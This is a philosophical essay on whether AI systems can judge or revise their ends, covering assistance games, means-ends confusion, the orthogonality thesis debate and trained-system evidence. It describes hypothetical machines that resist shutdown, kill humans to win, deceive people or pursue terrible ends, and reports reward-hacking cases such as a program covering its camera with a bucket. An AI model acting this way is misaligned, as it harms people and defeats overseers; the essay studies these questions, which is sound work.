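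Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting what the person wants from deciding what to do about it. When it helped a simulated player build houses it had never seen, it did about 27% of the building and cut the player's actions from about 200 to 158. It also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single extra block, it removed the rest.

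This is good evidence that a machine can help with an objective it has to infer. But every player had a definite house to build, so the experiment can't show how such a machine would help someone who is still working out what they want.

Laidlaw and colleagues also claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception, and the hospital example shows why. Suppose the program could ask a leading question to which the managers always say yes. If its score came from their answer, the question would be worth 10 − 1 = 9, whatever they wanted. If its score depends on what they want, the question is worth −2 − 1 = −3 at p = 0.6, because the program learns nothing and then makes a change they may not want. The argument assumes that θ stays the same throughout the game, so it doesn't cover a program that could make the managers want something easier to provide.

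### Whether learning a person's wishes is judging an end

Suppose the program has been shortening the queue for new patients, and the managers begin to overrule it whenever a glaucoma patient loses her appointment. It infers that they care more about patients' sight than it had thought, and changes its rotas. One can say that it has judged an end and revised it, because it assessed punctuality by another standard, found that it mattered less than something else, and changed what it pursued. A program running on U₁ could not do this. Conscientious people sometimes learn the same way, as when a new nurse learns from her patients what good care consists of.

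One can also say that the program's final end was always to give the managers what they want, not punctuality. It pursued short queues because it believed the managers wanted them. They corrected that belief, which is the kind of correction Hume allowed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise describe the robot's goal as being, by design, to "optimize utility for H", where H is the human. Nothing the program observes can count against the goal of giving the managers what they want. If they came to want the blind woman left in pain, the program would learn this wish as readily as it learned their concern for sight. The goal also settles whose wishes count, so patients' objections would affect the rota only as far as the managers cared about them.

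The second answer is right about the program's final end, and the first is right about the instrumental ends that serve it. That still makes the program much safer in a hospital than one running on U₁, because most of the ends managers give software are instrumental.

Engineers could also make the program uncertain about the rule, for example by giving a probability of 0.7 to serving the managers and 0.3 to serving the patients. The program would then need a further rule for what counts as evidence about whose wishes matter. It can't get that rule from watching people behave, since managers and patients may each act as though their own wishes should prevail. The regress of standards therefore arises again for the further rule. People also have to stop at some standard, but on John Dewey's account they can later reconsider any standard they stop at, whereas this program can't reconsider the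 last rule its designers gave it.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different objection, that assistance games treat facts about how people behave as norms for how a machine should behave. It also distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether she has one. For instance, before the man looking after his father made his decision, he may have had no settled end for a program to discover.

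A defender could define θ as whatever the son would conclude after careful thought. The program would then have good reason to wait, or to help him think. But his conclusion might depend on which of his convictions the program brought to his attention first. If so, the program would be helping to produce the answer it was supposed to find.

### Why evidence changes beliefs and not utilities

These systems learn only by updating their probabilities. In *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, Vassend (2021) asks what justifies this, since the formal theory also allows an agent to update its utilities instead.

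The hospital example shows how this could work. Suppose new evidence raises p from 0.6 to 0.98, so that acting is now worth

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4

The program could instead leave p at 0.6 and change the two utilities to about 16.33 and −1:

0.6 × 16.33 + 0.4 × (−1) ≈ 9.4

If the system rescaled the utilities of its other options in the same way, it would make the same choices as before. Its choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, so the formula doesn't determine whether evidence should change the probability or the utility.

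Vassend argues that nothing justifies updating beliefs but not desires. The natural objection is that a probability can be more or less accurate. If the managers want the change, a probability of 0.98 is closer to the truth than 0.6, but no comparable fact seems to make a utility of 16.33 more accurate than 10. This objection assumes that utilities have nothing to be accurate about. Someone who agrees with Millgram that boredom can be evidence of what is worth doing would deny that.

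Value learning avoids the puzzle by replacing the question of what to want with the question of what somebody else wants. The second question has an answer that evidence can support. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* compares formal models of how preferences change. Value learning fits the most conservative model, which explains every change by new information and keeps fundamental desires fixed. The most permissive model also lets fundamental desires change.

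So we know how to change an end mathematically, but we still need a reason to change it in one direction rather than another. A programmer could write a rule that raised w by 10 whenever a patient went blind, which would roughly imitate the distress of the manager who met a blind patient. But someone would have to decide that blindness should raise w, and by how much.

### Taking a means for an end

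Even if the managers know exactly what they want, their behaviour may mislead the program about why they want it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

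Marklund and colleagues show how costly this confusion can be with an environment of three states. In the common state the reward is 0. In the second state, which the person values only as a step towards something else, the reward is −1. In the last state, which she values for its own sake, it is a large number M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. From the second state it can stay or move on to the last, and from the last it always returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always moving on:

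average reward = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

For example, let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Suppose the agent's learned reward function is correct except that it assigns 5 to the second state, because people were always pleased to reach it.

| What the agent does | Average by the learned reward | Average by the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays in the second state | 5 | −1 |

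The agent stays in the second state forever, so its average is −1, the worst possible in this environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing means with ends leads to this result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also show that a common method of learning rewards produces the confusion. People compare two short stretches of behaviour, and the method assumes that they choose based only on the reward within each stretch. But people also consider where a stretch leads. If they do this when comparing single steps, the method learns the future reward expected from each state and treats it as the reward for being in that state.

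An environment is vulnerable when the states that people value most are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward function had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsions. It learns from transcripts that getting a patient to resist for a minute is good, so it does this repeatedly and never cures anyone.

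The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for most real settings. Still, hospitals seem to offer the right conditions for it. A program that watched Bristol's managers cancel follow-up appointments to meet the waiting-time target would have had good evidence that they valued the target for its own sake. Uncertainty about their objective would help only if the program considered that they might be pursuing the target for some further reason.

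### Recording the reasons

One remedy is to record why people value things. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that a preference ordering contains no reasons. It can rank health above ice cream, but it can't easily represent that someone wants health so that she can be there for her children. It also makes a society's change from accepting slavery to rejecting it look like an arbitrary change of taste. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would store values together with their justifications and how they relate to one another. Alice's assistant would then have a record that she chose vegetables for her health.

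Edelman and colleagues also want these models to recognise when one value improves on another, for instance by correcting an error or omission. When honesty conflicts with tact, a broader value, such as respect for the listener, might explain when each should prevail. This is close to Richardson's idea that ends should support and explain one another.

In one early method, a language model interviews people about hard choices, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, and records answers such as kindness or compassion rather than political slogans. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

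A program with such a record could do more for the hospital than estimate w. If the managers had said they wanted short waits to reduce harm to patients, the program could check the target against that reason and report what the target leaves out. But it would need a standard for what counts as an omission, and on the main version of the proposal that standard comes from the person or community who holds the values. That person could be Cohen's Mafioso, who could give his interviewer a well-organised set of values in which loyalty to the family explains when to be gentle and when to kill.

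Some of the theories that Edelman and colleagues draw on set a stricter test, requiring reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. This would exclude the Mafioso's code, but only if we assume, as Habermas had to, that he owes his victims a justification. The proposal still faces the regress, but it stops at a set of rules for improving ends instead of a list of ends, and people with different ends may find those rules easier to share.

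### A layer that questions the objective

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) objects that assistance games infer what people want without assessing whether those wants are wise. Chang proposes a separate layer above the optimiser to decide whether an objective is worth optimising at all. This layer must establish how far ahead the objective counts consequences, whose welfare it includes, and which losses would be irreversible.

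Chang divides this work among four components. One reshapes the utility function before the system starts to optimise it, and another checks whether the proposed action is admissible under legitimate governance. If the two disagree, a third component, the controller, can revise the objective, take a reversible holding action, refer the case to people, or refuse. The fourth lets people change the layer's rules.

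U₁ would do badly on all three counts, since it leaves out later harm, follow-up patients and irreversible loss of sight. The layer might have stopped the program before any patient lost an appointment, if someone had set it to include follow-up patients among the people affected. But Chang gives no formulas for the layer's measurements and no experimental results, so nobody yet knows how reliably it would detect a group its designers had forgotten.

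Chang also wants some rules to resist later revision, and takes Odysseus's ropes as the model. The layer has to distinguish legitimate requests to change its rules from requests made by people who have captured the institution. Chang suggests checking for proper authorisation, real accountability and signs of capture, but admits that this test doesn't resolve every case.

A working layer of this kind would judge an end, since it would assess the objective by a standard other than the objective itself. If it replaced U₁ with something better, the whole system would have revised what it pursued. But the layer takes its own standards as given. "Wisdom must be installed, not deduced", Chang writes, and the system would need another layer to examine why irreversible losses matter. Chang leaves that question to people, probably rightly, since managers and patients can argue about the layer's rules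 as they did about the eye clinic's. The layer would carry out whatever they decided without assessing whether they were right.

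## Whether greater intelligence would bring a change of ends

Every machine in the previous section takes its final standard from its designers. A much more intelligent machine might change that standard. People sometimes stop wanting something they have always wanted after thinking about it, and a machine that thought better than people could presumably do the same. Müller and Cannon use this idea against the usual case for AI risk. They claim that nobody has explained how a machine could be clever enough to threaten humanity and still be unable to consider whether its end is worth pursuing, though they don't claim that clever machines would be good.

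### Two premises and two kinds of intelligence

The case they criticise has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any ends.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to the extinction of humanity.

People often support the first premise with an idea that I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good had in mind general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given end. Müller and Cannon accept both premises on these readings. But the conclusion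 doesn't follow if "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but then the second premise covers only part of what the machine can do. Müller and Cannon therefore try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their ends and a superintelligence should be better at it. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody, since a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it infers that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help it to win. To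 infer this, it has to reason about the world beyond the board.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of his army. The soldier is good at finding ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and his problem stays much the same all day. The general's problem keeps changing, so she has to notice what matters now, and she may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a dangerous machine would have to be like the general, and that it would be arbitrary to suppose it could keep widening its view but never far enough to ask whether its end was good.

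The comparison with the general shows less than they want. When she gives up a battle, she drops an instrumental end because it no longer helps her win the war, just as a paperclip maximiser would drop its plan to buy steel. She may never ask whether the war is just. Their better example is an adult who lets a young child win at chess because he thinks the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. He judges winning by another standard, but he already cared about the child's enjoyment. A machine whose only end is winning cares about nothing else, so taking a wider view could not remind it of another end.

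### Unable to reflect

Müller and Cannon consider four explanations for why a generally intelligent machine might keep a terrible end. It might be unable to reflect on its end, or able to but never do so. It might reflect but never revise the end, or revise it but not act on the revision. They think all four explanations conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their ends, revise them and act accordingly.

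To illustrate the supposed inability, they list fourteen thoughts that a vastly improved Go program might have. They take defenders of the usual case to be committed to saying that the program could have four of these and not the other ten. Six of the fourteen are enough to show the difficulty:

| Thought | Supposedly open to the program? | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Yes | Facts |
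| I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances | Yes | Facts, plus the end of winning |
| Dominating the world may cause suffering | No | Facts |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | No | Facts, plus almost any end |
| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal | No | A standard other than winning |
| Some things are more important than my winning at Go | No | A standard other than winning |

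There seems to be a principled line between the conclusions the program could reach and those it could not, but Müller and Cannon have drawn it in the wrong place. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have no reason to deny that the program could learn what domination would do to people, or that consistency is useful. They need to deny only that it could reach conclusions that require a standard other than winning.

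Häggström thinks the program could at least consider those thoughts. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than people's in virtually every domain of interest, and ethical reasoning is one such domain. Häggström finds the word "accessible" ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But a more intelligent machine will find it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false.

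He then argues that some of the ethical thoughts are false from the program's point of view. One of them is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For an agent whose only end is winning at Go, an outcome's utility is the number of games won, and if everything else is equal, that number is the same either way:

U(humans dead, n wins) − U(humans alive, n wins) = n − n = 0

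So the program rejects the thought, and does so because it reasons well.

This works only if words like "utility" and "better" refer to the speaker's own end. When the blind woman at the eye clinic claimed that the staff had no good reason to ignore her pain, she was not describing her utility function. Häggström sees the problem and tries definitions that don't mention the program's end. On one, an act has negative utility if it leads to more violations of the Ten Commandments. On another, it does if it reduces the world's pleasure minus its suffering. The program could discover that killing everyone has negative utility in either sense and carry on, because its end concerns only Go. Such a discovery could lead the program to reconsider its end only if some things are objectively bad and knowing this affects what a machine does.

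Defenders could instead say that nobody can reflect on ends, because any end is as good as any other. Müller and Cannon object that a person who warned of existential risk would then only be saying that extinction is bad by her own ethics, and couldn't discuss the matter with someone whose ethics welcomed it. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is highly sceptical of moral realism and argues about ethics almost every day. He is right that people can argue without believing in objective values, as long as they care about some of the same things. But an opponent of moral realism would share no values with the Go program, and so would have no basis for arguing with it.

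### Able but unwilling

Häggström is confident that a superintelligence would reflect on its instrumental ends, since choosing those well is a large part of what makes it intelligent. He is less sure about final ends. People seem to step back from their lives more than other animals do, and a superintelligence might do so even more if one extrapolates "wildly". But he thinks this could depend on how engineers design the machine. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), takes the idea behind the orthogonality thesis to be that a superintelligence might be unwilling, rather than unable, to reflect on its final ends.

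Müller and Cannon note that exceptional skill at planning seems to require an understanding of other agents, including how they reflect on their goals. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to keep people from stopping it would have to predict their objections to turning the Earth into paperclips, and it might state those objections better than they could. But it would use them as information about what people will do next, just as the scheduling program used the manager's plea for glaucoma patients. A machine can describe other people's judgements of its end well without judging the end itself.

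Lack of interest therefore can't protect the maximiser's end. If the end survives, it does so even though the machine knows the full case against it.

### Reflection by the present end

Häggström expects the machine to keep its end because it would assess any alternative by that end, which is the reasoning behind goal preservation. He allows for exceptions only in special situations, such as an ultimatum from a more powerful machine. Müller and Cannon point to human beings, who they think could reflect on an end as bizarre as counting grains of sand and revise it, even if they had grown up with it. Häggström replies that people may be flexible only because they are confused about what they want, and that a superintelligence wouldn't have this confusion.

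Each side uses the word "intelligence" in a way that assumes part of its answer. Müller and Cannon expect general intelligence to include the ability to revise goals. Häggström proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental, because he can hardly think of an aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. But an ability can serve a goal and also produce results that count against that goal. A company may hire an accountant to help it make money, and she may find that it ought to close. A paperclip maximiser is built roughly as if the company had arranged for her to report only findings that kept it open. Häggström's reasoning is correct for such a machine, but it doesn't show that every highly intelligent machine would be built that way.

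So he does assume, as he admitted about his answer to Lindenfors, that the machine has a stable final end, which is part of what is in dispute. His account of people rests on a similar assumption. If people have no final ends, which he thinks possible, then someone who drifts from aim to aim isn't overlooking anything, and her changes of mind are not errors that a clearer-headed machine would avoid.

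Dung offers two other explanations of why people revise their ends and a superintelligence might not. One is that people's real final ends are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That is hard to believe, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and most of what people care about, including their children, is not a means to eating or breathing. His other explanation is that people and AI systems are very different. He thinks that in many of today's systems a process independent of their reasoning sets their ends, and that the same may not be true of people. This is more plausible, and it makes people's revision of their ends weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would revise its own.

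Müller and Cannon have a harder task than they acknowledge. The usual case can do without the word that caused the trouble:

1. People may build a machine that plans much better than they do and that they can't control.
2. Such a machine may have a terrible end and keep it.
3. So such a machine may do terrible harm.

This version of the argument doesn't equivocate, because it never mentions intelligence. To refute it, an opponent would have to show that a machine able to plan so well could not keep a terrible end, or would be very unlikely to. People sometimes change their minds, but that isn't enough to show this, since some very able people pursue terrible ends all their lives. Häggström similarly stresses that "existential risk" is a claim about probability. Someone who thinks the machine might well give up its terrible end has a reason to lower her estimate of the danger, but not to zero.

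### Finding an end groundless

Reflection could also leave the machine without any end. In *Artificial Intelligence, Rationality, and the World Wide Web* (2018), which appeared in the journal IEEE Intelligent Systems, Justin Murphy uses Adorno and Horkheimer to argue that a superintelligence that examined itself would find its end unjustifiable and might stop. Horkheimer's distinction fits this debate well. An essay on China and AI from the publisher Urbanomic even restates the orthogonality thesis as the claim that instrumental and objective rationality are not intrinsically united. Murphy's reasoning can be set out like this:

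1. A superintelligence that examined itself thoroughly would ask what justifies its final end.
2. Instrumental reason can't justify a final end.
3. So a superintelligence with only instrumental reason would find its final end unjustified.
4. An agent that finds its end unjustified has no reason to go on pursuing it.
5. So the superintelligence might stop.

The second step is Horkheimer's and follows from what he meant by subjective reason. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which is also the hardest to defend. "Unjustified" can mean that nothing supports an end, or that something counts against it. Horkheimer's argument shows at most that nothing supports the machine's end, which is equally true of every other final end, including any end that stopping might serve. A machine that stopped because it couldn't justify making paperclips would be following the rule that it should pursue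 only what it can justify, and instrumental reason can't justify that rule either.

The expected utility formula makes the same point. Suppose a paperclip maximiser becomes 99% sure that nothing is worth pursuing, and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that paperclips are worth what it always thought. It can make 1,000 clips or stop. If nothing is worth pursuing, both options have a value of zero:

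EU(continue) = 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

EU(stop) = 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0

The machine carries on, and would do so however small the 1% became, because the possibility that nothing matters adds the same amount to each option's score. If it became completely certain that nothing is worth pursuing, both options would score zero. It would then have no reason to continue or to stop, and what it did next would depend on how its designers had programmed it to break ties. It would have a reason to stop only if it gave some weight to the possibility that making paperclips is *bad*.

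Horkheimer and Adorno expected people to keep acting even after they had lost their reasons for doing so. Juliette, as they describe her, finds no value justified and carries on with her crimes. Murphy's superintelligence also resembles the sceptic they criticised. It rejects its end for a reason that applies to every end, so it learns nothing about what to do instead.

His conclusion is more plausible for the kind of agent Korsgaard described, which pursues an end only because it thinks it has a reason to. A woman who becomes a lawyer because she thinks the work is useful may resign when she finds that it isn't. Similarly, a machine built to pursue an end because it believed the end was justified could stop if it lost that belief. People might find that reassuring, but stopping could be dangerous if the machine was running a hospital. A machine that simply maximises paperclips wouldn't stop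 for this reason, because its pursuit of paperclips doesn't depend on believing that they are worth making.

### Knowing better and carrying on

The last possibility Müller and Cannon consider is that the machine would revise its end but not act on the revision. Häggström rules this out by definition, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. By that definition, a machine that kept making paperclips would not have revised its end, though it might still have judged that end to be bad.

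Moral philosophers call the human version of this weakness of will, in which a person sees what is right but isn't moved enough to do it. Müller and Cannon treat the machine's lack of moral motivation as an extra assumption that defenders of the argument could add to save it. They ask whether anyone can have moral insight without moral motivation. A machine that isn't moved by morality could still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

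Dung thinks defenders of the orthogonality thesis don't need an extra assumption, because the thesis was about motivation from the start. It separates intelligence from final ends, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might correctly answer every question about what one ought to do and not care. If it cares only about the number of paperclips, no amount of moral reasoning will give it a motive to do anything else.

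This distinction undermines a common inference from what present-day AI can do. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests language models on decisions that robots and AI systems face in science fiction. It reports that a model understood the ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario, and presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. The result is good evidence that the model can tell which decision people would approve of. But a paperclip maximiser could also tell this, and would need to if it meant to deceive people.

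### From moral knowledge to motivation

Dung's reply assumes that a machine can know what is right and remain unmoved. Many philosophers have denied that this is possible. If they are right, and if there are moral truths to know, then greater intelligence might bring better ends after all:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
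3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it (motivational internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would be moved to do what is right.

Häggström calls the combination of assumptions needed for this result the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but concedes that if it holds, most of his reasoning about paperclip maximisers fails, because we could then expect the machine to give up its end for one closer to what morality requires. His internalism is stronger than the third step, since it holds that whoever knows what is right is compelled to do it. Under the weaker third step, a machine that is moved "at least somewhat" to spare human lives might be moved a thousand times more strongly to make paperclips.

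*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also holds that moral agents, unlike objects subject to physical laws, can break the laws they are under, which is why people can praise or blame them. Such an agent can know the moral law and ignore it, so the argument needs something like a strong form of internalism to show that an AI would live by moral truths if they exist.

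Philosophers are divided about these premises. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Dung cites the answers of those who specialise in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of all respondents.

| Accept or lean towards | Metaethicists | All respondents |
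|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 62.07% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% | 26.12% |
| Motivational internalism | 41.18% | 41.01% |
| Motivational externalism | 44.80% | 39.33% |

Externalists hold that a person can judge an act right without being moved to do it. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* reports that 11.69% of respondents were undecided between internalism and externalism, and 6.30% found the question too unclear. In its comparison with the 2009 survey, support for internalism fell from 34.91% to 29.63%, while support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%.

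The argument needs both realism and internalism, and the table doesn't show how many philosophers accept both. If metaethicists' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would (0.6535 × 0.4118). The real figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists. One reason is that someone who thinks moral claims describe facts independent of human wants has to explain why those facts, unlike the height of Kebnekaise, should move everyone who learns them. A survey can't settle who is right, but it does show that many metaethicists don't hold both of the views the argument needs.

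Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the third step states. Under what Dung calls conditional internalism, someone who judges an act right has a reason to do it, or is moved to do it, provided she meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A depressed person, for example, may know that she ought to answer a friend's letter but feel no inclination to. A superintelligence might fail to meet the condition. Nobody would expect it to be psychologically normal, and if being practically rational includes being moved by moral judgements, we cannot assume that a superintelligence is practically rational without assuming what the argument is meant to show.

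Dung's main reply grants internalism in its strongest form. He considers the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. She might be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but feels no pull towards doing what she calls right. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists cite the amoralist as evidence against internalism. Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges anything to be right. Perhaps she lacks full command of moral words or, as the philosopher R. M. Hare suggested, uses them in inverted commas, so that by "wrong" she means only what other people call wrong.

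Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what intelligent beings will do. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalists would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

His reply shows that the argument is ambiguous in much the same way as Müller and Cannon found the case for AI risk to be. Knowing that killing is wrong can mean being able to give the right answer and defend it, or it can mean making a sincere judgement in the internalist's sense. Intelligence may well bring the ability to give right answers, but the professor has that ability and isn't moved. A sincere judgement would move the machine, but we have no reason yet to think that intelligence leads to such judgements.

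A defender could say that sincere moral judgement is part of ethics, and that a machine worse than people at any part of ethics wouldn't be a superintelligence. That may be true, but it affects only what we call the machine. Dung notes that an AI that isn't a superintelligence might still overpower humanity by being superior in a few strategically important domains. A machine that planned better than every government and corporation would be just as dangerous if it didn't count as a superintelligence, just as Enoch's shmagent could carry on as before after learning that it wasn't an agent.

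A better defence would be to deny that the professor understands morality as well as she seems to. Someone who has never felt pain can learn a great deal about it and may still miss something that bears on how to treat people who are suffering. If some moral knowledge is like this, a machine unmoved by morality would eventually get moral questions wrong. But its mistakes would give it a reason to change only if they hampered its planning, and to plan, a paperclip maximiser mainly needs to know how people will behave.

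Greater intelligence could still improve a machine's ends if externalism is true. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that an externalist can believe that an AI might commit itself to a course of action on the basis of its own moral judgements, even though those judgements don't motivate it by themselves. It would need a separate motive, such as a standing desire to do whatever is right. If engineers could give a machine that desire, greater intelligence would improve what it pursued, provided there are moral truths and it could discover them. The machine would resemble the scheduling program that learns what the managers want, except that it would learn what is right.

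A machine moved by moral truth might not be good for people either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not that arrangement, so it would convert them too. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine gets the other galaxies, but a machine committed to the true morality would have no reason to accept it. Müller and Cannon also allow that human extinction might be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it and think it might happen without harming anyone. Ends that are better by an objective standard could therefore be worse for humanity than the ends people would choose for a machine.

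### What each side still has to show

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have described a possible machine and shown that its end would survive reflection, but they haven't shown that the machines people build would have a definite end that controls how they assess every alternative. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It adds that classical decision theory assumes the same separation by treating what an agent knows and what it prefers as independent variables. This is a reasonable complaint against anyone who takes the theory's formula as evidence about real machines. But the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and ends are possible, so showing that one of them is unlikely doesn't refute it.

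As Dung states, critics of the thesis would have to show that having certain final ends is a precondition for having, or learning, certain problem-solving abilities. It might turn out, for instance, that nothing could learn to cooperate with people over many years without coming to care about keeping its promises. Peter Railton has suggested that moral learning and other learning depend on each other in something like this way. We can't settle whether he is right by defining intelligence, because the question is about how systems learn.

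Other answers are possible besides the two extremes. Häggström, developing a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's end as a point that moves through a space of possible ends as the machine revises it. The point might move like a ball on a surface. If the orthogonality thesis holds for all machines, the surface is nearly flat and the ball stays almost anywhere engineers put it. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, the surface is a single bowl and the ball rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. But the surface might have several hollows, and then a machine's final end would differ from its first but depend on it. To get the ball into a good hollow, engineers would have to know the shape of the surface beforehand and start the ball on the right slope. Häggström also mentions that the ball might never come to rest.

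## What trained AI systems show about capability and ends

Nobody knows the shape of Häggström's surface. But engineers have trained a great many systems since he described it, and researchers have begun to measure what those systems prefer and how they behave. Their results bear on three claims that people often run together:

- **Possibility:** a very capable system could have a terrible end.
- **Method:** people could build such a system by some method.
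- **Tendency:** the methods people use now tend to produce such systems.

The possibility claim is roughly the orthogonality thesis. One working machine with a terrible end would prove the possibility and method claims for its own level of capability, but it might be an exception, so the tendency claim would remain open. If every model on the market had decent ends, that would count against the tendency claim, but it wouldn't disprove the possibility claim, because someone could still build a different kind of machine.

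### Training a system to pursue almost any reward

Dung uses the way engineers train machines to argue that a system's skill is independent of what it pursues. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to receive more. In the standard version, people write the rule for the reward, and nothing the program learns changes that rule. Dung argues that engineers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward. Even large models capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to maximise something as simple as a video game score.

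Thorstad's evidence includes systems that earn high rewards in ways nobody wanted. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points forever by moving in circles instead of playing as the designers intended. A program rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. Another program was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top. It stood the red brick on its end and let go.

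These programs show that people can train a system to pursue a worthless end skillfully, at least when the skill is narrow. Dung accepts that the argument may not extend much further. He calls it an open question whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex, real-world tasks. If only a few kinds of reward could, a system with that ability could pursue only a limited range of ends. These programs can't settle the question because they lack that ability.

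Dung also infers that the reward determines the system's final end, using "goal" in a thin sense that describes patterns of behaviour. Thorstad mentions a case that makes this doubtful. Engineers trained a program to open chests with keys, and when they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The program had kept its skill but pursued something its trainers had not intended. Skill and good ends are still separate in this case, but engineers have less control than Dung's argument suggests, because choosing the reward does not guarantee the end they want.

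Language models are a harder case for Dung. They first learn to predict the next word in human text, and then go through reinforcement learning, in which people's ratings of their answers supply the reward. Dung thinks this second stage brings commercial language models within his argument. But he admits that the final end of a system trained without reinforcement learning is harder to identify, and that some philosophers think systems trained only on examples can't have goals. He also exempts machines that infer the reward from people's behaviour, as in assistance games.

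### Whether learning about the world brings values with it

Peter Railton (2020) doubts that engineers could easily separate skill from values. An agent has to learn to respond to features of a situation that bear on what is true and to features that bear on what is right. He suggests that neither ability may develop fully without the other. In a passage Dung quotes, Railton says that sensitivity to ethical features might be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". His evidence includes research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths.

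That evidence is suggestive, but a single abnormality could damage a person's moral and cognitive abilities separately, even if neither kind of learning depends on the other. Unlike a machine that learns from text, people also learn about the world while depending on parents and friends who react to their behavior. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his hypothesis, if true, would undermine the tendency claim but not the possibility claim.

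Dung replies that Railton's hypothesis is about moral understanding, and that a system could understand morality without caring about it, as the amoralist does. This answers Railton only if responding appropriately to someone's pain means just noticing it and classifying it correctly. If a learner has to be moved by other people's pain to learn what it needs to know about them, then some abilities require certain ends, which is what Dung says an opponent would have to show. Engineers could also test Railton's hypothesis by training a model to stop responding to ethical features. If the hypothesis is right, the model's other abilities should get worse.

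Francis Heylighen's August 2026 paper *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives an evolutionary argument for a similar conclusion. Even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it gets scarcer or the poison stronger. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Evolution kept adding such filters, and an animal's eyes and memory also prioritise whatever might help or harm it. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

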